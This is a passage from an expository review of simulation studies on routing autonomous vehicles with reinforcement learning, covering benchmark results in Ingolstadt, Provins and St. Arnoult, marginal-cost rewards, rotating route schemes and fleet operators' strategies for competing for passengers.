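In all of these runs the human drivers had stopped learning. The junction may also explain why traffic can tip into the worse equilibrium once human drivers switch routes with a probability of 10 per cent. If each of the 12 remaining human drivers switches independently, at least one car leaves route 0 on 72 per cent of days. Any car on route 1 makes some cars on route 0 wait, and the AVs learn from those waits. Each AV that moves to route 1 adds to the priority traffic. Switching back is harder, because a lone driver who returns to route 0 has to give way to all the traffic on route 1.

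The network was built to contain a trap, and the extra 15 seconds come from one junction, so the 29 per cent should not be read as a forecast for a city. Real towns have give-way junctions everywhere, but most trips pass many of them, and drivers have more than one alternative. The test is good evidence that simultaneous learning can fail even when nothing else hinders it. Larger networks are better suited to finding out how often it fails on ordinary streets.

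### Results on real street maps

The URB benchmark offers the widest comparison. Akman and colleagues ran its main task on the French towns of St. Arnoult and Provins and on Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent of drivers becoming AVs that trained for 6,000 days. AVs trained with IQL or IPPO were each rewarded for their own short trips, while those trained with MAPPO or QMIX were all rewarded for short trips across the whole system. The table gives the average trip time in minutes during the test phase, over five runs, as they report it for the final version.

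| Who or what routes the 40 per cent | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, as before | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 3.15 | 2.67 | 4.11 |
| Random choice | 3.38 | 2.93 | 4.40 |
| IPPO | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.37 |
| IQL | 3.36 | 2.91 | 4.41 |
| MAPPO | 3.35 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| QMIX | 3.24 | 2.94 | 4.47 |

No learning algorithm matched the human drivers on average travel time in any of the three places. Trips took between 5 seconds longer (QMIX in St. Arnoult) and 16 seconds longer (QMIX in Ingolstadt) on average. Most of the results were close to those of random route choice, and some were worse.

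QMIX in St. Arnoult, the smallest network, was the one partial success. In four of five runs (two of three in the first version of the benchmark), its AVs had shorter trips than the human drivers had before the mutation. The average for all vehicles still rose from 3.15 to 3.24 minutes, so human drivers lost more time than the AVs gained. Human drivers had longer trips with every learning algorithm on every network. Akman and colleagues report that vehicles also drove more slowly and covered more distance, because learners that hadn't found good routes took detours.

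The simplest method, the all-or-nothing rule, beat all four learning algorithms everywhere. Under this rule, every AV takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads, every day, whatever the traffic. The rule also cut the average trip by 8 seconds in Provins and 6 in Ingolstadt compared with human routing, presumably because the simulated drivers sometimes pick a slow route and the AVs that replace them don't.

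The rule would do badly on busier roads. At the river crossing, it would put all 400 AVs on A and make A slower than B. Its success in these towns suggests they have little congestion for better routing to avoid. Sending 40 per cent of the vehicles down random routes lengthens the average trip by only 5 to 7 per cent, so a good route is often only a few seconds faster than a bad one. Hundreds of other learners change travel times by more than that from one day to the next. This makes the better route hard to identify and helps to explain why the learners do poorly.

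URB can't show whether team learning is better than independent learning, because the two families of algorithms also had different goals. QMIX might have done well in St. Arnoult because of its method or because of its reward. An algorithm's rank on one network with one goal also seems to be a poor guide to its rank elsewhere. In earlier experiments with RouteRL, Akman and colleagues found that IQL earned the highest reward in Ingolstadt when 20 of 100 drivers became selfish AVs. On URB's Ingolstadt task, with far more learners, IQL did slightly worse than random choice. Among the malicious AVs in Cologne, VDN did best.

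The AVs' lead in RouteRL's Manhattan experiment shrank when their share rose from 12.5 to 20 per cent. Harder learning could also explain this, but crowding alone would have the same effect, since the selfish fleet at the river crossing loses its lead as it grows without any learning. Both effects get stronger as the share grows, so the advantage early AVs get is a poor guide to what later AVs will get.

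The position paper that Psarou and colleagues presented in 2026 added a larger test to the one on the two-route network. They report that learning failed or took very long in both simple and complex networks, and that in Ingolstadt the AVs hadn't reached the optimum after many simulated days and travel times kept fluctuating. Some fluctuation is normal while AVs are still experimenting, so it is weaker evidence of damage than results from the URB test phase, which comes after training.

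In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues reported a contrasting result, again in Ingolstadt with 40 per cent AVs. After 10,000 days of training, selfish AVs had shorter average trips than human drivers. Among other differences from URB, the AVs trained for 4,000 days longer, and each one received an estimate of the current travel time on every route, while the URB vehicles saw which routes earlier vehicles had taken. The researchers didn't test which difference mattered.

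The AVs' success came partly at the expense of others, whose travel times rose by 1.7 per cent.

### What training on real roads would cost

Simulated days run quickly, but on real streets each one would take a full day. The 8,000 days of the two-route test would take 22 years of daily trips, or 32 years at 250 commutes a year. URB's 6,000 days would take 24 years at the same commuting rate.

Adding vehicles doesn't shorten the learning period much. Each AV makes one trip a day and learns the travel time of one route. AVs making the same trip can pool what they learn, but in Provins almost every vehicle has its own trip, so there are few whole-route times to pool. A fleet could still combine travel times for individual streets, as navigation services do, which would greatly reduce the experimenting needed, but the learning AVs in these studies don't do this.

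Throughout this time, the city would have half-trained AVs on its roads. In URB's test phase, learners still added between 5 and 16 seconds to the average trip, and the delay is similar at the start, when the AVs choose routes nearly at random. If the delay is 10 seconds, a town with 1,000 commuters has 2.8 hours of extra driving every morning, or about 42 minutes per person per year. Few people would notice, but the delay would affect everyone, including people who never agreed to take part, and the extra distance would also increase fuel use and emissions.

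Human drivers would react too, so the AVs would have to adapt to another source of change. When someone's usual road is slow for a week, they try another, and the AVs that had just learned to use or avoid that other road have to learn again.

### Could operators avoid these failures?

The algorithms have already improved somewhat and may improve further. Ingolstadt's AVs did worse than human drivers in URB but better than them in 2026, and changing the reward fixed the problem in the two-route test. So the pessimistic 2025 view that learning at this scale doesn't work now looks too strong. Longer training looks less promising, since Akman and colleagues extended QMIX's training to 20,000 days and got diminishing returns, with poor results on the larger networks. AVs that learn badly slow everyone down, including their own passengers. Better learning doesn't guarantee better traffic, though,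 because selfish AVs that learn well can still slow the people around them.

An operator could keep the learning out of the city by training its AVs in a simulator and releasing them only when training is finished, which is how the October 2026 study frames its method. The weak point is the simulated human drivers, whose habits stay fixed while the Ingolstadt AVs train.

Some evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that learned policies can perform worse outside the simulator. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that plans the movements of several vehicles in a simulation, in a detailed digital copy of their laboratory and on physical vehicles, without retraining it. Its performance dropped, partly because the hardware's software is organised differently from the simulation. This problem should be smaller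 for route choice, since steering a vehicle is more delicate than picking a route. For route choice, the important difference is between how simulated and real people respond, which a laboratory with model traffic can't measure. An operator could reduce the risk by training against many different models of drivers and keeping only routes that do reasonably well under all of them.

Trial and error may not be needed at all, since traffic engineers have calculated equilibria for decades. The Frank-Wolfe method, one of the standard tools, starts with any traffic pattern and calculates the travel time on every road. It then works out the pattern that would result if everyone took the route that is now fastest, and blends some of that pattern into the current one, using the travel-time functions to choose the proportion. It repeats these steps until the pattern stops changing.

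At the river crossing this takes one step, and no car has to try a slow route. With all 1,000 cars on A, the fastest route is B, and the best mix of "all on A" and "all on B" is the equilibrium, with 755 cars on A and 245 on B. If the calculation adds the delay each car causes others to the car's own travel time, the same step gives the system optimum.

Akman and colleagues argue in the RouteRL paper that classical discrete optimisation fails when thousands of vehicles choose among hundreds of routes at once. Psarou argues more precisely that game theory solvers can't handle so many players, and that methods like Frank-Wolfe miss interactions between individual vehicles because they treat traffic as a continuous flow. This matters in the two-route network, where the results depend on cars waiting for particular other cars at a junction. A formula that treats each road separately can't reproduce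 this.

Planners already solve for equilibrium on networks with over a million origin-destination pairs, so size alone isn't the obstacle. To include junctions, an engineer can replace the travel-time formulas with a simulator, run it, move a small fraction of the vehicles to routes that turned out faster, and repeat. Moving only a fraction each time avoids the mass switching that happens when many vehicles learn at once. URB compares its learners with human drivers, random choice and the all-or-nothing rule, but not with a method of this kind. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the learners fail because the routing problem is hard or because trial and error is a poor way to solve it.

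It is also unclear whether any operator would route its vehicles by having them learn from rewards. The 2026 position paper assumes this, and the RouteRL paper says only that companies such as Tesla and Waymo will use some kind of algorithm. A company with maps and live traffic data can instead send each car down the fastest route at that moment, which seems the more natural starting point. The long training times would then be irrelevant, because the vehicles would need no training.

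But the swings at the river crossing would remain. The 400 AVs there only compared two travel times and took the better route, as a car with live traffic data does. If the data are a few minutes old and many cars react to them together, they can all arrive on the road that used to be empty. A dispatcher can prevent this within one fleet by counting the cars it has already sent to each road, but it can't count the cars that another company's dispatcher is sending there in the same minute.

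## Can autonomous vehicles be routed so that human drivers do not pay for it?

When selfish AVs in Ingolstadt learned faster routes, the remaining human drivers had longer trips. The most direct remedy is to include the delay an AV causes in the reward it learns from. In simulations, this removed about a third of the human drivers' added travel time without lengthening AV passengers' trips. Reducing it further requires some travelers to take slower routes, and researchers have proposed several ways to decide who.

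### Counting the delay to others

Psarou and colleagues give each AV this reward after every simulated day:

r = −(own travel time) − β × (extra time imposed on all others)

An AV's marginal cost is the extra travel time it causes other vehicles. To measure it, the researchers simulate the same day again without that AV, keep every other vehicle's route and departure time, and add up the changes in the others' travel times. The weight β determines how much this delay counts. With β = 0, only the AV's own travel time counts, and with β = 1, a second of anyone else's time counts as much as a second of its own.

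Suppose three vehicles make the same trip, and vehicle 1 is an AV. They can take a short route, where vehicles have to give way at a junction, or a slightly longer one, where they have priority there. Vehicles 2 and 3 take the short route. All times are in seconds.

| Vehicle 1's choice | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Extra time for 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority route | 54 | 62 | 59 | 20 |
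| Short route | 55 | 50 | 53 | 2 |
| Not on the road | – | 50 | 51 | – |

A selfish AV takes the priority route because it is one second faster. With β = 0.1, the reward is −54 − 0.1 × 20 = −56.0 on the priority route and −55 − 0.1 × 2 = −55.2 on the short one, so the AV takes the short route. Its passenger loses one second and the other two vehicles save 18. Any β above 1/18, or about 0.06, leads to the same choice.

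Subtracting the score for the day without vehicle 1, as in a difference reward, removes most of the noise from the other vehicles' choices. The subtraction doesn't change which route scores best, because the score for that day doesn't depend on vehicle 1's route.

Even a small β can achieve much of the possible time saving. If all 1,000 vehicles at the river crossing were AVs with β = 0.1, about 715 would take A, and the average trip would last 15.7 minutes. That is 44 per cent of the way from the user equilibrium (16.4 minutes) to the system optimum (14.8). The first vehicles to leave A lose very little time and help hundreds of others, so a small weight is enough to move them. Further savings require vehicles to give up more time.

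### A network where nobody has to give way

Psarou and colleagues first tried the idea in 2025 on the two-route network, where it brought the average travel time back close to what it was before there were any AVs. In the quickest runs, the AVs came near the best pattern after about 100 days, while IDQN took about 400.

In their measurements, removing one AV from the priority route saved an AV waiting at the junction 21 seconds. Removing another saved the waiting AV 9.6 seconds, even though the removed vehicle had set off later. Whether the AVs counted the delay to everyone or only to other AVs made little difference, presumably because a car with priority holds up both AVs and human drivers.

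In this test the researchers set the weight β to 200. They first compressed each vehicle's delay to a number between −1 and 1, so with times in seconds the term depends more on how many vehicles an AV delays than on how long they wait. This large weight does no harm here because the short route is best for the AV and for everyone else. For weights up to 100, the researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' routes and found the same single equilibrium, with everyone on the short route.

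The proof that the term doesn't change the equilibrium assumes that when an AV saves time by switching routes, the others save time too. That isn't true at the river crossing, and it won't be true in most towns. Experiments on the two-route network can therefore test whether AVs can learn, but not whether anyone would accept a slower route.

The same study includes a short test in St. Arnoult, with 10 AVs among 111 vehicles. Six of the ten AVs had shorter trips when they chose routes by counting the delay to everyone, but one vehicle, whose trip fell from 400 to 393 seconds, accounted for nearly all of the AVs' gain. The combined travel time of all 111 vehicles fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, which is less than the variation between runs and therefore little evidence of an effect in either direction.

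### Ingolstadt and Provins

The October 2026 study is a much better test because it simulates many more vehicles in Ingolstadt and Provins. The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed when AVs replaced 40 per cent of human drivers. A plus sign means a shorter travel time. The figures for β = 0.2 are approximate because the study gives them as rounded differences.

| Weight β | Human drivers | AVs | All vehicles |
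|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about +2.5% | about +0.4% |

Human drivers still lose time when AVs use β = 0.1, but about a third less than with selfish AVs. In URB's version of Ingolstadt, human trips averaged 4.2 minutes. Selfish AVs add about 4 seconds to a trip of that length, and AVs with β = 0.1 add just under 3.

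Psarou and colleagues conclude that AVs are also better off when their route choices take others into account. But the gain of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.7 points, so it is safer to say that they lose nothing. The improvement for human drivers is better supported, at 0.6 points with a variation of about 0.2.

The pattern was similar in Provins. Selfish AVs slowed human drivers at every automated share tested, and setting β = 0.1 reduced the slowdown. With β = 1, the gap between human drivers and AVs nearly closed, but AV trips and the average trip across the town took longer.

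This last result is odd, because in theory β = 1 should be better for the town than a smaller weight. With β = 1, an AV's reward is minus the total travel time of all vehicles, plus an amount that its own choice can't affect. Whenever one AV raises its reward by switching routes, total travel time therefore falls by the same amount. The human drivers had stopped learning, so they couldn't undo the gain as they do at the river crossing.

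The problem probably comes from how the AVs learn. Removing one car changes the timing at many junctions, so some vehicles arrive a few seconds earlier and others later by chance. The marginal cost adds up these chance differences across the town, and a larger β gives them more influence on what the AV learns. If this is right, averaging several reruns per AV would allow a larger β but take more computing. The study didn't test this.

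### Why did these AVs beat the drivers they replaced?

The learners that Akman and colleagues tested in URB did worse than human drivers in the same two towns. The longer training in 2026 probably explains little of the difference, since QMIX improved little in URB even with far more days of training.

The travel-time estimates given to the AVs in the 2026 study may have helped. But 306 of Ingolstadt's 1,035 vehicles are the first to make their trip that day, so they have no earlier vehicles to learn from. The same is true of almost every vehicle in Provins, where the AVs still had shorter travel times than the drivers they replaced.

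The 2026 AVs also used a different algorithm, REINFORCE. It is an older and simpler method in which each AV becomes more or less likely to choose a route depending on the reward that route brought. REINFORCE belongs to the same family as IPPO, which failed in URB, so the algorithm isn't an obvious explanation either.

Finally, the human drivers may have been easier to outperform in the 2026 study, where they draw their routes at random from learned probabilities. URB's drivers take the route with the highest expected benefit, which leaves fewer good routes for AVs to find.

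The gains are also small compared with a result in URB, where an all-or-nothing rule that ignores traffic cut the average travel time in Ingolstadt by 2.4 per cent. The best marginal-cost reward in the 2026 study cut it by 0.88 per cent. The two studies differ in their human drivers, so this does not prove that the simple rule is better, but the 2026 study should have included it.

### The cost of four million extra days

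With about 414 AVs and 10,000 days of training, the method needs about 4.14 million extra simulations, each rerunning one day without one of the AVs. If each took a minute, a single processor would need almost eight years, but 1,000 processors could finish in about three days because the reruns are independent. An operator can't rerun a real day without one of its cars, so this training has to happen in a simulator.

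To save computing time, Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the marginal-cost reward only to the AVs with the most influence on traffic. They sampled 800,000 days with different combinations of routes. For each AV, they calculated the town's average total travel time under each route the AV might take. AVs with larger differences between these averages got higher impact scores. The AVs with the highest scores learned with the marginal-cost reward, and the others stayed selfish. The simulation counts in the table include the 800,000 sampled days for methods that need them.

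| AVs with the marginal-cost reward (β = 0.1) | Extra simulations | Human drivers | Considerate AVs | Selfish AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −1.66% | – | +3.74% |
| 10%, picked at random | 0.42 million | −1.60% | +3.45% | +3.78% |
| 10% with the highest impact | 1.22 million | −1.50% | −0.18% | +4.21% |
| 40% with the highest impact | 2.46 million | −1.25% | +3.30% | +4.10% |
| 50% with the highest impact | 2.87 million | −1.17% | +3.51% | +4.05% |
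| All | 4.14 million | −1.06% | +3.79% | – |

Applying the reward to only the top 40 per cent of AVs takes about 40 per cent fewer simulations and keeps about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. But the considerate AVs do worse than the selfish ones in every mixed case. When only the top 10 per cent are considerate, their passengers travel slightly more slowly than before they switched to an AV, while the other AV passengers save over 4 per cent. The study doesn't report how the same 41 or so vehicles do when every AV is selfish, so part of this gap may come from differences in their trips.

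A company that owns all the AVs could accept this arrangement, because the fleet's average trip is as short as before and it could offer lower fares to passengers with longer trips. Individual owners don't have these reasons to accept it, and those whose cars have high impact scores would save time by switching the considerate setting off. Each owner who did so would reduce the benefit to human drivers.

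### A planner that steers human drivers

In an older line of work, the city chooses the AVs' routes. In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) train a single controller that routes all the AVs to influence where human drivers go. Every simulated minute, the controller receives the number of vehicles on each stretch of road and a list of lanes closed by accidents, then sets the share of departing AVs that takes each route. Human drivers shift gradually towards routes that look faster. The controller learns by PPO, the method behind IPPO and MAPPO, to keep the number of vehicles on the network low.

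Their model includes traffic jams that reduce the number of cars a road can carry, which BPR functions leave out. As a result, the same demand can lead to good or bad equilibria. The controller has to respond to current conditions and lead traffic out of a jam, because traffic that starts in one may stay there even if the AVs take the routes of the best equilibrium.

In the main tests, AVs made up 60 per cent of the vehicles. On a network with four origin-destination pairs, the queue grew throughout the six simulated hours when every vehicle chose its route selfishly, but stayed under control when the learned planner routed the AVs. On three motorway routes from downtown Los Angeles to the San Fernando Valley, vehicles choosing selfishly mostly avoided the longest route unless the others were blocked or congested. The planner sent AVs along it from the start and came close to the best equilibrium.

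The AVs in this model also drive closer together than human drivers, which raises road capacity. The comparison between planned and selfish routing is still fair, because the selfish AVs keep the same short gaps. With only 40 or 50 per cent AVs on the Los Angeles routes, the same demand exceeded the roads' capacity, and the planner could slow the queue's growth but not stop it.

Lazar and colleagues warn that their method may not scale to much larger networks, and they suggest using many learning agents instead. The Csömör and Ingolstadt studies have since done this, though without a central planner. Yi and Wei prove that AVs that choose routes to reduce total travel time do just as well without a central controller, but their proof covers only settled traffic. It therefore gives little evidence about jams and accidents, where Lazar's planner helped most.

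The planner's AVs often take the longer routes. At the best equilibrium, human drivers have the shortest travel time available, and AV passengers travel for at least as long. Both groups may be better off than in a queue that keeps growing, but each AV passenger would do better in a car that chose its own route. Lazar and colleagues assume that people will buy rides instead of cars, and that the city can make a deal with the fleet's owner, for example through tolls that vary quickly from street to street. The owner would need to pass on some of the money to passengers.

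Charging human drivers would avoid the need for such a deal, but democratic societies have repeatedly rejected congestion pricing because drivers consider it unfair or unnecessary, according to *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (Brown and Das, 2026).

### Taking turns on the slow route

The slower routes would be easier to accept if everyone took them in turn. Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, give the example of three drivers who each need 5 minutes when they don't coordinate. If two take 3 minutes and the third takes 6, the average falls to 4. If they rotate, each driver has two fast days and one slow day, so after three days all of them have averaged 4 minutes.

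Such a cycle always exists, because the drivers on a trip can each move one place along the list of route assignments every day until everyone has had every place. This can take as many days as there are drivers. At the optimum for the river crossing, 597 drivers take A and 403 take B, and because these numbers have no common factor, a simple rotation takes 1,000 days. With 600 and 400 instead, the average trip time is practically the same and the cycle takes five days. Each driver would take A three times a week and B twice, spending a total of 74 minutes compared with 82 at the user equilibrium.

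Hoffmann and colleagues calculated cycles for 2,078 origin-destination pairs in Barcelona. The median length was 11 days, but 5 per cent lasted more than 90, and the longest took 777 days, or about three years of commuting. They therefore suggest a simpler rule that gives the next day's fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. In Barcelona, this cut their measure of inequality to 16 per cent of its initial value after five days and 7 per cent after ten. The rule also works when the number of drivers varies from day to day.

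The potential time saving in Barcelona is modest. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 670 vehicle-hours, or 3 per cent, though the totals in their table differ by only about 490 hours. In five cities, travel at user equilibrium took 1 to 4 per cent longer than at the optimum.

The sacrifices are also small for most people. For 80 per cent of the Barcelona pairs, the slowest and fastest routes differ by less than a minute, but the largest difference is nearly ten minutes. How unfair this looks depends on the measure. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (2026) notes that a worst-case measure can depend on a single outlier and proposes using the average experience instead.

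Rotation can't help everyone, because drivers take turns only with people making the same trip. On 17.5 per cent of the Barcelona origin-destination pairs, the average trip is longer at the system optimum than at the user equilibrium, so everyone making those trips spends more time travelling even after a full cycle. Hoffmann and colleagues propose looking for the best pattern in which no pair has a longer average trip than before, but they leave the calculation to later work because it is mathematically difficult.

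Hoffmann and colleagues expect people to join because members would travel faster on average and could see their savings in a daily report. They haven't tested this and say it needs a separate study. The larger problem is that drivers can save more time by leaving the scheme. In the five-day cycle at the river crossing, a member saves about 8 minutes a week compared with the user equilibrium. A driver who stays out and takes A every day saves 21 minutes, as long as the others keep to the scheme. Hoffmann and colleagues mention expelling people who break the rules, but an expelled driver could still take A every day.

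The same problem arises with human drivers who never joined the scheme. Hoffmann and colleagues leave mixed traffic as an open question, but the river crossing example suggests an answer. Suppose 500 AVs take turns on the slower route and 500 human drivers care only about time. All the human drivers take A, which needs 12.1 minutes. To reach the optimum, 403 AVs have to take B every day, so the AVs average 17.5 minutes, more than a minute longer than at the user equilibrium. Taking turns spreads this loss evenly among the AVs but doesn't remove it. Their average trip is shorter than at the user equilibrium only when at least about 63 per cent of all vehicles are in the scheme.

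### Vehicles that can switch between human and automated control

Many new cars can already switch between a human driver and some form of automation. Brown and Das consider a vehicle in which several modes, such as the human, a driver-assistance system, a remote operator and full automation, can each choose the next turn. Each mode picks the route it estimates to be fastest for the vehicle, but the modes have different information. A control system decides only which mode is in charge at each junction, and it learns to favour the modes whose earlier choices added least to the town's total travel time.

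In one example, the active mode ranks a route expected to take 24 minutes above one expected to take 30. The control system predicts that total travel time on the network would be 83 minutes with the first route and 78 with the second, so it lowers its trust in that mode, and another mode takes control.

Brown and Das simulated the method on the road networks of Anaheim, Sioux Falls and Chicago. On average, total travel time was within 8.76 per cent of the best result that any sequence of mode choices could achieve, but simpler methods came about as close. In Sioux Falls, with one ordinary vehicle and light or medium traffic, using a single mode for the whole trip gave slightly better results. Even in heavy traffic, with a vehicle that counted as 30, the method's total travel time was less than 1 per cent lower than that of the closest earlier control-switching method.

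The simulations include only one such vehicle at a time, so they can't show what would happen if thousands of cars switched modes at once. The approach also works only when the human and the automated system would choose different routes, which they don't do if both have accurate travel times.

The person in the car has little reason to accept being overridden. Passengers at the river crossing or in a Wardropian cycle could at least know that they had agreed to a slower route. Here, the control system might take over because drivers had found a faster route, and Brown and Das offer them nothing in return.

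## What happens when fleets compete for passengers?

In most simulations so far, researchers set the automated share. In a real market, people would determine it by choosing between a fleet and driving themselves, and operators could pick routes with that choice in mind. An operator can win customers by offering shorter trips or by making driving less attractive. In recent models, the second method appears to attract people whom the first can't reach and to make travel times swing from day to day.

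### The choice between driving and joining

In the model of *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, everyone owns a car with an automated mode. Joining the fleet means switching that mode on and letting the operator choose the route, and drivers can change their minds every day. Each driver compares two numbers and takes the option with the lower one:

- Driving counts as t_min, the expected travel time on the fastest route.
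- Joining the fleet counts as γ × T. T is the average travel time that the operator offers this driver, and γ is the driver's discount factor.

The discount factor γ is below 1 for people who prefer riding in an automated vehicle to driving for the same amount of time, and above 1 for people who prefer driving.

The operator can give passengers different average travel times by varying how often each of them gets the fast route. If A takes 12 minutes and B takes 19, a passenger who takes A on five days out of seven averages 14. With two routes, the operator can deliver any set of promised averages, as long as each lies between the two travel times and together they average the same as the fleet's actual travel times. With more routes, meeting these conditions isn't always enough. Suppose a quarter of the vehicles take a 10-minute route, half a 20-minute route and a quarter a 30-minute route.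 The operator can't give half of its passengers an average of 10 minutes and the other half 30, even though the overall average would still be 20, because only a quarter of them fit on the fast route.

Drivers in this model believe the offers. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* adds experience. Each driver keeps a credibility score for each fleet, which starts at 1, and divides the offered time by it. After every trip with the fleet, the score changes:

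new credibility = 0.8 × old credibility + 0.2 × (offered time / actual time)

If a fleet promises 5 minutes and delivers 10, its score falls to 0.9 after one trip and approaches 0.5 after many. The driver then reads an offer of 5 minutes as 10, so a false promise works only for a while. The rule favors fleets with erratic travel times, though. Trips that alternate between 6 and 14 minutes average 10, but the score settles where the driver treats them as about 8.4 minutes.

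### When can one fleet win every driver?

Suppose one fleet carries all 1,000 people over the river crossing and routes them at the system optimum, where the trip takes 12.1 minutes on A, 18.8 on B and 14.8 on average. Anyone who leaves the fleet can drive on A every day. If the operator offers everyone the same 14.8-minute average, they all stay only if nobody's discount factor is above 12.1/14.8, or about 0.82. In the previous section, taking turns on the slow route failed because members could save time by leaving, but here a strong enough preference for automated travel keeps them in.

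The operator can do better if it knows each person's discount factor. A driver stays as long as the offer is no longer than t_min/γ. Averaging this over all drivers gives a condition that any fleet with a fixed routing pattern must meet to keep everyone:

average fleet travel time ≤ t_min × average of (1/γ)

At the river crossing, the average of 1/γ must be at least 1.22. If half of the drivers have a γ of 1 and half have 0.65, the average is 1.27. The operator sends the drivers with a γ of 1 over A every day, which is as good as they could do alone. The others share the remaining 97 places on A and average 17.5 minutes, which they count as 11.4. Nobody wants to leave the operator, and the city has the lowest possible total travel time.

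If nobody has a γ above 1, the operator can use an even simpler strategy that also works, which is to copy the routes that human drivers would choose. It doesn't need to know anyone's tastes, but the city saves no travel time, since every trip at the river crossing takes 16.4 minutes with or without the fleet.

No fixed pattern attracts people whose γ is above 1. The best fixed pattern for them is the fastest route every day, and they can drive that route themselves. To attract them, the operator has to offer something they can't get by driving.

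### Why random routing attracts the last drivers

That something is knowledge of which route will be fast. The study's example has two identical roads, each taking 1 + q units of time when a fraction q of the traffic uses it. Ninety per cent of drivers have a γ of 0.7 and the other 10 per cent have a γ of 1.3. Each day the operator tosses a coin to decide which road the 90 per cent take, and sends the 10 per cent down the other.

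The busy road takes 1.9 and the quiet one 1.1. The reluctant drivers always get the quiet road, which they count as 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. The enthusiasts always get the busy one, which they count as 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33. Someone driving alone doesn't know the result of the coin toss and averages 1.5 on either road. So nobody leaves to drive alone, although the average trip takes 1.82 instead of the 1.5 an even split would give.

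The study also describes how an operator could get there from a city without AVs:

| Stage | What the operator does | Time for the 90% | Time for the 10% | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, as everyone drives | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Copies human routes, and the 90% join | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Sends all its cars down one random road each day | 1.95 | 1.5 (still driving) | 1.9 |
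| 3 | Offers the quiet road to the 10%, who join | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.82 |

In stage 2, passengers' trips take 30 per cent longer than before, but the passengers stay because they count the ride as less than 1.5. In stage 4, the operator can look for a cheaper pattern that still keeps every passenger.

Driving alone takes no longer on average than it did at the start, because the travel-time functions here are straight lines. With BPR functions, which curve upwards, bad days add more time than good days save, so driving alone becomes slower on average as well as less predictable.

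Unpredictable travel times also hurt people who have to be on time. If a minute of lateness is twice as bad as a minute of arriving early, a driver has to allow for the slow day whenever its probability is more than one third. With the coin toss, the driver leaves 1.9 before work every morning and arrives early on half of the days, so driving counts as 1.9 in total. Fleet passengers don't have this problem, because the operator knows the day's travel time and picks them up accordingly. The quiet road can then attract people with a γ of up to 1.7, compared with 1.4 if punctuality doesn't matter.

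The strategy depends on drivers not knowing in advance which road will be quiet. If a navigation app showed them before they left home, anyone could take that road with a travel time of 1.1, and even the enthusiasts would gain by leaving the fleet. Live traffic data shows a queue of fleet cars once it forms, so the strategy would work best on drivers who set off early. The model doesn't include departure times within the rush hour, so it can't show how many drivers that would be.

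### Does random routing pay when there are two fleets?

In *Randomized routing strategies*, "market efficient" means only that randomized routing wins customers, but the simulated trips get longer and less predictable.

In these simulations, 200 people choose each day for 300 days whether to drive or use one of the fleets, of which there are one or two. The city pays the operators from traffic taxes according to their number of users, so there are no fares. Two identical routes take 10 minutes each when the traffic splits evenly. Human drivers choose between them with the logit formula, using average travel times over the last one to nine days. The choice rule matters because travel times varied strongly even without a fleet when all the human drivers always chose the route that had been faster.

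The baseline fleet splits its vehicles evenly and lets passengers take turns. The first randomised method picks a fast route at random each day and reserves it for the passengers with the highest discount factors (γ), keeping that group as small as it can without losing passengers. The second method works out how often each passenger needs the fast route. For example, if 60 cars are on one route and 140 on the other, the trips take 6.8 and 14.8 minutes, and a human driver who guesses averages 10.8. A passenger with a γ of 0.7 accepts the slow route every day. A passenger with a γ of 1 needs the fast route on half of the days, and one with a γ of 1.2 needs it on 73 per cent of them. Above about 1.6, even the fast route every day isn't enough.

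With one fleet, the second method won more drivers than the first, and both beat the even split. With two fleets, one that kept to the even split did worse than a randomising rival, but when both randomised, neither method was reliably better. Competition therefore pushed the second operator to randomise too.

A different payment rule did discourage it. The study tests this payoff for a fleet:

(1 − μ) × market share + μ × (lowest possible average travel time / actual average travel time)

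At a μ of about 0.5, the even split became competitive with the randomised methods. In the example above, the 60–140 split raises the average trip from 10 to 12.4 minutes, so the second ratio falls from 1 to 0.81. With equal weights, randomising is therefore worthwhile only if it adds more than 19 percentage points of market share. About 12 per cent of the simulated drivers have a discount factor above 1 for a given fleet, so a lone operator can't gain that much by winning them over. One drawback of the ratio is that it covers all traffic, so a fleet that keeps to the even split also scores lower when its rival randomises.

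The evidence for all this is thin, because the routes are identical and the operators know everyone's discount factor. In a SUMO simulation with 150 vehicles and stop signs, a randomised fleet also got a higher share than the even split, but again on two equivalent routes. Nobody has tested the strategy on a street map, where human drivers have more ways to avoid the busy roads.

Real operators also compete on price. *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates two robotaxi companies that learn to set fares and position empty cars, using taxi data for one evening hour in three US cities. Compared with a monopoly, competition lowered fares by up to 27 per cent in San Francisco and cut the companies' combined profit there by 15.2 per cent. Waits generally got longer because each company had fewer cars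 nearby. The model assumes that the fleets' own cars don't slow traffic, so it can't show how price competition would affect congestion. A fleet that can attract passengers by cutting fares may have less need to sabotage driving.

Regulators could also change fleets' incentives. In simulations with Manhattan data, *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (2026) finds that fixed penalties for surge pricing cut the share of travellers facing excessive prices from 22 to 1 per cent.

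### Several fleets that only want short trips

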